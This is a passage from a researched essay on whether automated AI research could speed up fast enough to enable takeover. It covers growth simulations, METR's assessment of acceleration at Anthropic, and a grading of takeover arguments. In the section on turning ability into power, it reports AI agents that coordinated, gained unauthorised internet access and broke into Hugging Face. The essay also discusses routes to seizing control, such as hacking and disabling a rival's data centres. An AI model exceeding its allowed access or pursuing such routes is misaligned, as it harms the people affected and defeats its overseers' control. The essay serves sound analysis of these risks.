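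The estimate of past gains doesn't show how far the method could go, because developers made those gains on a series of new models, each with new room for improvement. If most of the possible improvement to a given model comes in the first few weeks, companies would still need to train new ones, and the generation time would stay close to the length of a full training run. If one model could keep improving for years, the generation time could fall to days. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either workaround can go. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

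## How large the gain would be, and in what abilities

A feedback loop can accelerate and still stop after a few doublings, or improve only abilities that give nobody much power. A takeover argument depends on the acceleration lasting and on the gains reaching abilities such as hacking, persuasion or military planning.

### A simulation of the whole run

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulate AI progress from the day a company fully automates its research. They assume the company replaces each researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast, so research labour rises 900-fold. They also assume that the stock of chips stays fixed and that nobody pauses the work to check whether it is safe or legal. They run the simulation many times, each time drawing four inputs at random from the ranges below and calculating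 how software improves.

| Input | Low | Median | High | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 | Small surveys, other people's forecasts, a simple growth model |
| Returns to research effort (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 | Data on computer vision, with five adjustments |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of AI progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 | A comparison with human learning, mostly guesswork |
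| Number of times the pace doubles when parallel labour doubles | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Judgement |

The first input is how much software progress speeds up on the day AI research is automated. In one survey that Davidson and Houlden use, five AI researchers guessed how much an automated workforce would speed up AI progress overall, and their average answer was fivefold. If software accounts for half of all progress, that means a tenfold speed-up in software. When the same researchers estimated each source of speed-up separately, the total was 28-fold. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, uses an estimate of 21, reached after asking researchers how much they would slow down with a tenth of their compute. A growth model gives 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, and note that weaker AI systems may already have found the easiest improvements by then.

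All these figures are opinions or follow from assumed parameters. The growth model also assumes that labour can replace experimental compute fairly easily (σ = 1). If σ were 0.5 and the two inputs had equal weights, extra labour could at most double research input, so the speed-up would be at or below the bottom of the range.

The second input, r, determines whether progress speeds up or slows down after the jump. Davidson and Houlden start from an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision, double it to 2.8 because more efficient training also produces more capable systems, and raise it to 4 to include improvements made after the main training run. Then they lower it to 3 because experimental compute no longer grows, to 1.7 because researchers can no longer look for algorithms that work only on larger hardware, and to 1.2 because progress before automation will have used up some of the easy ideas.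 Their correction for experimental compute lowers r by a quarter, whereas Ho and Whitfill divided by three. Dividing by three here would bring r down to about 0.75 after the hardware correction, and the typical run would slow down from the start.

Even when r starts at 1.2, the acceleration is mild. Each doubling of software initially takes about 3% less time than the one before. In the model, r also falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the limit, so a run that starts at 1.2 stops accelerating a sixth of the way to that limit.

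### How far software could improve

Davidson and Houlden estimate that limit by comparing AI training with human learning. They assume that a brain performs about 10^24 operations in 30 years of learning, and that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10^28. On those numbers, AI training could become 10,000 times more efficient before it matched human learning. They call this a "very toy calculation" and widen the estimate to between 100 and a million times.

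Davidson and Houlden then list seven ways a machine could learn more efficiently than a brain. For example, a brain has about 10^14 connections but takes in only about a billion pieces of data in 30 years. By the rules that developers use for language models, this is far too little data for a network of that size, and correcting the imbalance might make learning 10 to 100,000 times more efficient. Better teaching material might multiply efficiency by 3 to 300, and copies that share their internal states directly, instead of communicating in words, might multiply it by 3 to 10. Multiplying all seven ranges gives a gain of between 10^4 and 10^14, but Davidson and Houlden reduce the upper figure to 10^10 because some of the items may overlap.

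Together, the two parts leave room for a 10^6- to 10^16-fold improvement. Effective compute, the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they equate this improvement with 6 to 16 years of progress at that rate. They call the limit "a massive remaining uncertainty". The largest gain in training efficiency they cite from past data is about 100-fold in three years.

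The loop could also stop well before the limits of learning in general. Ord lists several lower ceilings, including the best that silicon chips can do, the best that neural networks can do, and the information available in the training data. The starting system might also have flaws that it can't remove from its successors. In that case, intelligence explosions that began with different systems could end at very different levels of capability.

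A fixed stock of chips might also cap capability, because some algorithms are useful only with a lot of training compute. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme model, in which capability equals training compute T multiplied by either T or algorithmic efficiency A, whichever is smaller. If T is 100 and A starts at 10, in arbitrary units, capability starts at 1,000. Better algorithms can raise it to 10,000, when A reaches 100, but after that they add nothing until the company gets more chips. Davidson and Houlden assume instead that each doubling of effective compute keeps improving capability as much as it has in recent years, even if all the increase comes from software.

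### What produces the headline probabilities

Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. These years of progress include the usual contribution from growing compute. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has supplied only half of recent progress, so without growing compute, it would have to advance by six years' worth to produce three years of overall progress.

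The table shows how much of this comes from the feedback loop by comparing the full simulation with a constant pace of progress. If software progress jumped by the initial speed-up and then stayed at that pace without reaching a limit, three years of progress in one year would require a speed-up of at least 6. The simulation draws the speed-up from a range of 2 to 32, spread evenly on a ratio scale, and 60% of such draws exceed 6.

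| Progress at recent rates | Full simulation | Initial jump, then a constant pace |
|---|---|---|
| Three years or more within one year | 57% | 60% |
| Ten years or more within one year | 18% | 17% |
| Three years or more within four months | 41% | 21% |
| Ten years or more within four months | 12% | 0% |

Over a full year, the loop barely changes the probabilities, because it speeds progress up in some runs but fades or approaches the limit in about as many. The chance of three years of progress in one year therefore depends mainly on the guess about the initial jump. If every speed-up in the range were half as large, the 60% in the last column would fall to 35%. Over four months, the loop matters much more. It roughly doubles the chance of three years of progress and accounts for the entire chance of ten years. An argument in which governments have only a few months to respond therefore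 depends far more on premise 3 than one in which they have a year.

Davidson and Houlden also tried two variants. The first adds the time needed to train new systems. This changed the results by no more than two percentage points, but the variant lets training time halve whenever the pace of progress doubles, with no minimum. In the second, AI speeds up research gradually in the years before full automation. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%, partly because this variant uses a higher r and a more distant limit. They think averaging a thirtyfold pace over a year would require a completely new approach to AI or an enormous gain in efficiency.

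AI progressed from GPT-2 to ChatGPT in three years, and from ChatGPT's first model to o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, in another three. Davidson and Houlden use a guess by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt to describe what six years of progress would bring. A company that began with 30,000 AI systems at the level of top experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, would end with 30 million, each thinking 120 times as fast. The new systems would also surpass the best human researcher by almost three times the gap between that researcher and a typical one. This last claim assumes that ability keeps rising with effective compute well beyond the range of human talent, which nobody has been able to check.

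### Twenty million researchers

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could run 20 million automated researchers, assuming no gain in running efficiency. They divide the 10^13 tokens that the chips can generate in a day by the 5 × 10^5 that a model produces in a researcher's working day. The first number includes all the computing power OpenAI has for running models, including what its customers use. The second measures only how much text the models produced, and they may have done less useful work than a person would in that time. If an expert-level system needs ten times as many tokens for its reasoning, the same chips could run only two million researchers.

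Davidson and Houlden use a different method and also get about a million workers. They suppose that a company can perform 10^21 operations a second, that a human brain performs 10^15, and that the AI system does as much research per operation as an expert's brain. For a company with 1,000 researchers, a million workers would be about a 1,000-fold increase in labour, close to the 900-fold increase at the start of their simulation. Both methods show that the company's chips could support a very large number of workers if a system as good as a human researcher needs roughly as much computation as they assume, but neither can show when such a system will exist.

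They also don't show that a million average researchers can do what a few excellent ones can. Some research divides easily into separate tasks. For example, a thousand average programmers can look for bugs in a thousand parts of a program. But if progress depends on noticing that the whole field is pursuing the wrong idea, a thousand people who don't notice are no better than one. Davidson and Houlden expect a copy of the best researcher at a company to be worth much more than 30 average researchers. The *AI 2027* forecasts give a fivefold speed-up for AI systems that match the best programmers but may have weaker research judgement, and a 417-fold speed-up for systems that match the best researchers. Nobody has measured such an effect, but these forecasts show how much can depend on ability when there are already many researchers.

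The headcount therefore overstates what the first automated researchers could do if they are competent but unoriginal. Later, it would understate the effect of an improvement that made all of them as good as the best human researcher, because their number would not change.

### More copies, better researchers or broader ability

Takeover arguments often shift between three kinds of gain. Lower running costs let a company use more copies of the same AI system. Better research ability lets each copy contribute more to developing the next system. Broader ability includes strategy, persuasion, engineering and anything else needed to gain control. A model that predicts large gains of one kind doesn't necessarily predict large gains of the others.

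Many growth models describe only AI systems becoming more efficient to run, which Ord calls an "efficiency explosion". Running more copies can still increase their power. If a system can already find weaknesses in computer networks, a thousand times as many copies can examine many more networks. But they may still fail at a task that no single copy can do, such as predicting how a foreign government will react to a threat.

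Davidson and Houlden combine the different gains in one number. They count any improvement as a doubling of software if it helps AI research as much as doubling the number of copies would. This requires estimating how many extra copies a gain in ability is worth. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that a doubling of training efficiency is worth about 1.7 doublings of the workforce, while studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. They use 2, which is why r rose from 1.4 to 2.8 in the second step of their estimate.

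As a check, they also estimate r for running efficiency alone and get a value between 1 and 2, which they consider broadly consistent with their median of 1.2. But this estimate leaves out the reductions for fixed compute and fixed hardware scale that they applied to their main estimate. Applying both lowers it to between about 0.4 and 0.8. At those values, acceleration from efficiency gains alone would probably fade, so the case for acceleration depends on AI systems becoming better researchers as well as more numerous.

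Cunningham and colleagues ask whether gains in research ability would spread to other work. Their feedback loop needs only the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms. Broad capabilities depend on how much of each algorithmic improvement carries over to them. For broad capabilities to accelerate as well, the condition is

total elasticity + s > 1

The total elasticity determines whether progress in algorithms accelerates. The new term, s, is the percentage change in the carry-over when A rises by 1%. If the total elasticity is 1.2 and s is −0.3, each doubling of A makes algorithms improve about 15% faster but weakens the carry-over by 19%, so broad capabilities grow about 7% more slowly. The company's research would accelerate while its systems improved more and more slowly at everything else.

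Gains might carry over less well to some abilities because AI systems learn best where a computer can check their results. It is much harder to check whether a diplomatic strategy was wise than whether a new algorithm trains a model faster. For this reason, Ord thinks even unlimited effective compute might not make current kinds of AI better than people at everything. Cunningham and colleagues expect progress at first to be rapid in software, games and mathematics but slow in messier fields.

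Despite this division, hacking is a dangerous ability that may improve along with programming, because a program can often check immediately whether an attempt to break into a computer has worked. Chan and colleagues also mention cyber operations as a field in which AI systems could become superhuman long before they are superhuman in general. Persuasion is harder to practise at scale because the system needs people's reactions, and military planners can rarely test a second plan under the same conditions. An argument in which AI systems gain control by hacking therefore requires less capability gain from the loop than one in which they outwit governments in every field.

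Narrow progress could also lead to broad progress. An AI system that searches for better algorithms might discover one that learns from far fewer examples, or that keeps learning while people use it. Either would help in fields where data are scarce. Cunningham and colleagues consider this possible, but they think automated researchers might be good at steady improvements and poor at such breakthroughs. There is no reliable estimate of how far gains would carry over to the abilities that matter most to takeover arguments. General capability indices have risen steadily with compute, but they might not show whether a system is much better at mathematics than at military strategy.

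Some measures also make a gain look larger than it is. Ord's example is the average time between a system's mistakes. If a system goes from one mistake in 100 tasks to one in 10,000, it is 100 times better by this measure, but its success rate has risen only from 99% to 99.99%. That could be a huge improvement for a long project that a single mistake would ruin, but the system might still be able to do only the tasks it could do before.

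### From ability to power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that the slow pace of real-world use limits how much power AI can bring, however capable it becomes. Chan and colleagues, who take an intelligence explosion seriously, similarly accept that even systems that surpass people in general might not speed up technology much, because scientific experiments take time, new materials need supply chains, and companies have to follow regulations. For example, an AI system might design a better weapon in an afternoon, but producing it in a factory could take years.

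Intelligence may also help less in a conflict than one would expect. Ord notes that even a perfect reasoner could lose a game if its opponent starts with a large enough advantage. It would still have to do experiments to learn about the world, and it might be unable to predict chaotic systems or the choices of other agents.

One reply is that a takeover doesn't require the whole economy to adopt AI. Hospitals and construction firms may take decades to change how they work, but an AI company can use a new system internally on the day it finishes training. Some kinds of power also require little physical activity. Chan and colleagues describe how, in 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents assigned separate cybersecurity tests coordinated with one another, gained unauthorised access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No customer had to adopt the agents first.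 But gaining control that others can't reverse would take far more than breaking into one company, and would probably require lasting command of computers, money, weapons or people.

Physical delays can also help an attacker. A virus copies itself and spreads on its own, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, transport it and give it to each patient. AI could speed up the design of both and leave the defenders further behind. Attackers and defenders are more evenly matched on computer networks, because defenders can use AI to find and repair weaknesses at the same speed. Chan and colleagues add that organisations may still be slow to install the repairs.

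A small group with privileged access to AI systems could instead work through institutions that already have power. It might use the AI to persuade key officials or, over a longer period, to automate government functions so that it no longer needed the cooperation of many civil servants or soldiers. Neither route requires building new factories. The second requires the government to adopt AI first, so the objection about slow adoption applies fully to it.

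The objection is therefore strongest against arguments that need large quantities of new technology and weakest against those that rely on computer networks or existing armies. It also weakens with time. If AI systems gain an ability in a month but people need five years to put it to use, the loop gives the systems an advantage they can't fully exploit until well after others have seen it.

### How a faster pace widens a lead

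What an attacker can do also depends on how capable its rivals are. Cunningham and colleagues warn that small differences in technical skill between companies could become large differences in power. The arithmetic is simple if two companies follow the same path and one stays three months behind the other. At today's pace, with algorithmic efficiency doubling every 4.5 months, the leader's advantage is

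2^(3 / 4.5) ≈ 1.6

If progress becomes ten times as fast, efficiency doubles every 0.45 months, and the advantage becomes

2^(3 / 0.45) ≈ 100

With a hundredfold advantage in training efficiency, the leader could train a system that its rival would need 100 times as much compute to match. Effective compute has recently grown tenfold a year, so this advantage is equivalent to about two years of AI progress at that rate. The rival is still only three months behind, but the gap in capability is as large as a two-year delay would produce today.

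The result depends on the follower staying three months behind. The table shows the leader's advantage in efficiency for shorter delays.

| Delay between the companies | Today's pace | Three times as fast | Ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 1.6 | 4 | 100 |
| One month | 1.2 | 1.6 | 4.7 |
| Nine days | 1.05 | 1.15 | 1.6 |

If progress is ten times as fast, the follower must cut its delay from three months to nine days to keep the gap at 1.6. It might do so by hiring the leader's staff, stealing its models or learning from its published work. But the leader has good reason to keep its methods secret once they are this valuable. Even ideas that spread within a month would arrive too late to keep the gap small. The follower could also fall further behind if investors give the leader more money for chips.

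A limit on software efficiency would eventually close the gap. Suppose that efficiency can rise only 1,000-fold after automation. At ten times today's pace, the leader reaches that limit about four and a half months after automating its research. The follower automates three months later, so it reaches the limit three months after the leader. The leader has a hundredfold advantage for about six weeks, which then shrinks to nothing over the next three months. If the leader needed new factories or a new army to exploit its advantage, it would probably run out of time. It would have a better chance if it could use existing computer networks to disable its rival's data centres during those six weeks.

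## What has been measured inside AI companies

A tenfold pace is still hypothetical. AI companies have reported much smaller increases, and most of the data behind them are confidential. Few of the published figures are relevant to premise 3, which requires progress to keep accelerating even if the company adds no staff or chips. The most direct evidence is a calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, who compare the current strength of the feedback loop with the strength that premise 3 requires.

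### A threshold of 15% per point

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. They ask how much each extra point has to raise research effort for the loop to sustain itself. The answer depends on two estimates. The first is r, the returns to research effort, which they set at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both seem to have grown about threefold a year. The second is how much the score rises when algorithms improve. In Epoch's data, doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same.

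If r is 1, doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency, which adds 4.5 points. The loop can sustain itself if those 4.5 points double research effort again, which is a continuous growth rate in research effort of about 15% per point.

The estimate of the actual gain starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive, and one had found that it slowed them down. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the system card (technical report) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff put their own productivity gain at about fourfold. Over 16 points, that is about 9% a point, well short of the 15% threshold, which would have taken a gain of nearly twelvefold.

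The fourfold figure is probably too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls a gain of that size very unlikely. Taken literally, it would mean that Anthropic would be just as happy to give up AI if its technical staff could instead work four times as fast at everything, from coding to meetings. Cunningham and colleagues also regard the figure as an overestimate, and add that labour is only one part of research effort. If labour accounts for a third of that effort, as one estimate of the cost of training models suggests, a fourfold gain in labour raises total effort by about 60%, or 3% a point.

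Other weaknesses could move the result the other way. The 9% is an average over 16 points, but AI systems may have become useful for research only recently. If the first eight points raised productivity to 1.3 times its starting level and the next eight raised it to 4 times that level, the second eight would have added 14% a point, close to the threshold. The models also differ, since the survey asked about Mythos Preview, while the 16 points separate two other models.

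The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues use a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, but they also cite an estimate of tenfold for the whole process of making a model. Using the tenfold estimate would raise r to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to 7%. But companies have recently been using far more AI labour in research. If research effort has grown faster than threefold a year and efficiency has not, r is lower and the threshold is higher.

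| Change to the calculation | Threshold per point | Estimated gain per point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 9% |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year | 7% | 9% |
| Labour is a third of research effort | 15% | 3% |
| Both of these changes | 7% | 3% |
| Most of the benefit came in the last eight points | 15% | 14% for those eight |

Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the gain without asking staff. Older research on the trade-off between training and running compute implies that a one-point improvement in an AI worker is worth between 15% and 30% more copies of it. If companies divide their spending efficiently, how much this adds to total research effort depends on the share of the research budget spent on running AI workers. For a point to add 15% to research effort, that share would have to be half the budget if the improvement is worth 30% more copies, and all of it if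 the improvement is worth 15% more. The real share is unpublished but probably still low, which supports Cunningham and colleagues' view that the loop is below the threshold. The 15–30% range is uncertain because it combines two studies that used different tasks and different generations of models.

### Two years of progress in one

If the feedback loop between AI and AI research is getting stronger at a company, its progress should speed up. The most thorough attempt to check this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 employees. They saw test scores for unreleased models and records of algorithmic efficiency, training compute, headcount and spending on AI agents.

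Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes the main findings. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, the company's models have been improving since October 2025 at an estimated 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concludes more broadly that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff disagreed among themselves and would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

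The estimate depends partly on models that the public can't use. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, three of these finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz points out that the released models alone are also consistent with a single jump from Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. One breakthrough could explain such a jump, but not a lasting change of pace.

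METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. According to Infobae, METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI but describes this number as very uncertain. It thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic credited people with the jump that came with Mythos but gave no details.

Together, these figures imply a smaller effect of AI than the headline suggests. If the old pace is 1 and the new one is 1.9, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9. Without AI, Anthropic would have progressed at 1.18 times the old pace, so AI sped up progress about 1.6-fold. The effect on software alone was probably larger. If algorithms and compute each supplied half of the old progress, and compute kept adding the same amount, the contribution from algorithms must have risen 2.8-fold to bring the total to 1.9.

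METR gives reasons its estimate could be too high or too low. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later rise. If a normal rate were 25% higher, the estimate would fall from 1.9 to 1.5. The index also favours tasks whose results are easy to check, and AI systems may improve faster on these than on other work. The estimate could be too low because some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and gains on the index have sometimes understated the models' practical effects.

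The result is still evidence against forecasts of a very small effect. METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, because research gets harder and depends on growing compute. Mowshowitz recalls that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

### How a weak loop can double the pace

A doubled pace makes premise 2 likely for Anthropic, at least on the tasks that the index covers. It is much weaker evidence about premise 3, because the company's supply of staff and chips wasn't fixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the staff of leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. METR found that growth in training compute had not sped up, but even growth at a constant rate helps to offset the increasing difficulty of research.

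Under these conditions, even a loop too weak to sustain itself can raise the pace permanently. Suppose that staff and chips keep growing at their old rates and that, without AI help, capability rises by the same number of points every year. AI systems then start to contribute to research. Their first contribution adds some extra points, which raise research effort and add a smaller number of further points, and so on. If a 1% gain in efficiency raises research effort by h per cent, and r × h is below 1, these rounds add up to a finite total. In the long run, the pace is

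1 + (r × h) + (r × h)² + … = 1 / (1 − r × h)

times what it was before.

The 9% estimate (8.7% before rounding) corresponds to an r × h of 0.56. The pace would therefore settle at 1 / (1 − 0.56), or about 2.3 times the old pace, even though 0.56 is well below the threshold of 1. The table applies the same calculation to other values, and its last column shows what would happen if the company stopped adding staff and chips. These figures are illustrations, not measurements, and assume that r, λ and β all equal 1.

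| Gain in research effort per point | r × h | Long-run pace while staff and chips keep growing | Length of each doubling of efficiency relative to the last, once they stop growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | unchanged | 2.0 |
| 5% | 0.33 | 1.5 times | 1.6 |
| 9% | 0.56 | 2.3 times | 1.35 |
| 12% | 0.78 | 4.5 times | 1.2 |
| 15% | 1 | keeps rising | 1.0 |

If Anthropic's pace has already settled at 1.9 times its old pace, r × h is about 0.47, with a range of 0.33 to 0.64 across METR's confidence interval. If AI accounts for only 80% of the acceleration, the central value falls to 0.38. All of these values are below 1. If r × h is 0.56 and the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the pace of a company that stopped hiring and buying chips would fall by half in about 13 months.

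But the pace may not have settled. A loop above the threshold would also pass through a doubling on its way to a tripling and beyond, so a single figure of 1.9 fits both a loop that can sustain itself and one that can't. A few more years of the same measurement could show which it is. If staff and chips kept growing at their old rates, a pace that levelled off near 2 would mean the loop was too weak to sustain itself, while a pace that kept rising to 3 and then 4 would mean it was above the threshold or getting stronger. METR mentions recent rises in some growth rates that could be an early sign of this, but they cover only a few months.

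The loop could get stronger because r × h isn't fixed. Going from 9% to 12% a point almost doubles the long-run pace, from 2.3 to 4.5 times the old one. A modest improvement in how well AI systems do research could therefore speed up progress a lot before the loop becomes self-sustaining. For a government trying to keep up, whether the loop is self-sustaining might matter less than how fast progress is, as long as the company can keep buying chips.

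### Bottlenecks and hidden evidence

METR also looked for limits that might soon stop the acceleration. It found no evidence that algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this, because its understanding of the limits changed several times as it received more detailed information. The finding also doesn't settle the dispute about experimental compute, because Anthropic expects to have more chips in a year, and a shortage could still hold back a company whose supply is fixed.

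Readers can't examine the reasoning because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to thezvi, the missing parts include the analysis of bottlenecks, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information from METR as too sensitive. Much of the evidence METR saw allowed several interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. The 1.9 comes with a confidence interval and a description of the index, while the 80% rests much more on METR's judgement.

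Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing details of what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster. This is a serious objection to publishing them if they are as valuable as he says. He acknowledged that Anthropic also has commercial reasons for secrecy. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them for its research.

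Some evidence suggests that Anthropic's own publications understated the acceleration in its AI development. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR compared the public and private versions of the company's August risk report and judged that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before it could do all of the work itself.

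Outside checks may become easier. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes an arrangement from October 2026 that gives six METR employees company hardware, office space and broad access to internal systems. They can publish assessments without Anthropic's approval, and the company may redact only limited categories of information, such as customer data and some details of model design. McCandlish said the November assessment was separate from this work and promised Anthropic's own analysis of its pace of progress within weeks.

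*Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), finds that AI companies don't report systematically on how much research they have automated, how much compute goes to AI-directed experiments, or how many improvements come from AI-generated ideas. Without those figures, we can't tell from Anthropic's doubled pace whether AI has sped up research as much at other companies.

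### Who does the research

Measures of automation provide evidence about premise 1 but little about premise 3. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share was 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings. If Claude instantly did work that had taken up 26% of research time, Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up to a factor of 1.35. Part of the 1.6-fold effect implied by METR's figures would then need another source.

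Staff at AI companies told METR in interviews that AI speeds up the work mainly by assisting people rather than through fully autonomous contributions, although there were signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. According to McCandlish, METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. Sarma and colleagues know of no disclosed AI system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor.

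Tests of research ability have had similar results. Cunningham and colleagues report that leading models generally beat people given eight to 40 hours on optimisation problems, but solve few complex debugging problems. In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. This matters for the loop because choosing what to try next is one of the tasks that would slow research if only people could do it, though picking the better of two options is a small part of running a research programme.

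AI systems that work alone may also run out of improvements quickly. Tom Cunningham and colleagues say that researchers have often noticed this informally. Cunningham and Manish Shetty describe it with an "apple-picking" model, in which an agent collects the easy gains and then finds little more. In July 2026, they and colleagues at METR followed this with *Expenditure Horizon*, which studies how to measure optimisation ability, using the small language model NanoGPT as an example. It is useful to track the cost of each further improvement. If an agent spends $100 on the first 1% gain and $10,000 on the fifth, the number of early successes is a poor guide to how long it could sustain a loop. If a newer agent can also get the fifth gain for $100, the loop has more room to continue.

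### What staff say about their own productivity

The largest figures come from self-reports, which are also the weakest evidence. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff who used the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to The Indian Express, this was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers, and because a gain for one person doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

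A twelvefold gain for individuals could be consistent with a doubled pace of progress. Davidson and Houlden's central assumption is that each doubling of parallel labour multiplies the pace of software progress by only 2^0.3, or 1.23, so twelve times the labour would make progress 2.1 times as fast. People also spend much of the time they save on work they would otherwise have skipped as not worth doing.

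If accurate, the rise from six to 12 would matter more for premise 3. On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, a doubling of research effort meets the 15% threshold if it comes from a gain of 4.5 points or less, so the polls, taken at face value, would put Anthropic at or above the threshold if the newer model scored no more than 4.5 points above Mythos 5. That limit falls to 1.5 points if labour accounts for only a third of research effort. Carefully measuring productivity with two successive models would be much more informative than either poll, and Cunningham and colleagues would like companies to measure productivity in randomised trials.

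Broader surveys give smaller numbers. METR (2026) asked technical workers early in the year how much AI had changed the value of their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. The same workers estimated a threefold change in their speed. METR expected this gap, since a person can finish more tasks without producing proportionately more value. Respondents estimated that the gain in value was 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and they expected it to reach 2.5 times by March 2027. METR gives tentative reasons to doubt the size of all these estimates, but the upward trend agrees with the other evidence.

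Records of code don't depend on self-assessment, but they have other problems. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applied several standard economic models to the eightfold rise in merged code that Anthropic had reported. He concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of the company's researchers. This result assumes that code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. If AI systems write longer programs for the same purpose, or if people now merge code that they wouldn't have bothered to write, the true gain is smaller. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

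### From a doubled pace to a forecast

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", and the company said in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) sets out the two conditions. Overall capabilities must be improving, or about to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The cause must plausibly be the automation of research rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, based on her reading of METR's public findings.

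That is a reasonable reading, but not the only one. METR's central estimate for the index is just under 2, and the lower end of its interval is 1.5. METR's baseline may also have been unusually slow, whereas the policy requires a comparison with the fastest earlier rate. The index also covers only well-specified tasks, not capabilities overall. Even a company that clearly met both conditions would have shown only that progress had sped up, not that it would keep accelerating with a fixed number of staff and chips.

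Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounded, a naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz quotes a similar forecast by Benjamin Todd, who extends Anthropic's automation index and projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Todd's forecast concerns who does the work, and it rests on six months of data from an index whose early gains may have come from the tasks that were easiest to hand over.

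The measurements can't yet establish whether Cotra's condition holds. If r × h stays at about 0.5, the pace of progress levels off at about twice the old one, and the next year brings about two more years of progress at the old rate. If r × h rises above 1 as AI systems take over more of the research, the pace keeps increasing and her extrapolation becomes much more plausible. Cunningham and colleagues say that tracking the strength of this feedback over time may be the most important empirical task in judging whether the loop will sustain itself.

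## Takeover arguments that state the fast loop without a model

Most of the well-known takeover arguments are older than the measurements from AI companies, so they support the fast loop with reasoning, analogies or guesses. Some hardly support it at all. A four-level scale helps to compare them.

| Level | What the author provides |
|---|---|
| Asserted | A statement that the loop will be fast |
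| Argued | Reasons, analogies or separate numbers, without an equation for how capability grows |
| Modelled | An equation that ties the rate of improvement to current capability, with values the author chose |
| Estimated | An equation of that kind, with values taken from data |

Good's "unquestionably" is an assertion. Davidson and Houlden's simulation reaches the top level, though several of its values are guesses.

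The scale grades how well a claim is supported, not whether it is true. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, describes a 1960 model of world population in which continued hyperbolic growth led to an infinite population by 2026. The model had an equation and real data behind it, but it was wrong. A bare assertion can turn out to be right, so a low grade means only that the evidence for the step has to come from somewhere else.

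### Proportional gains

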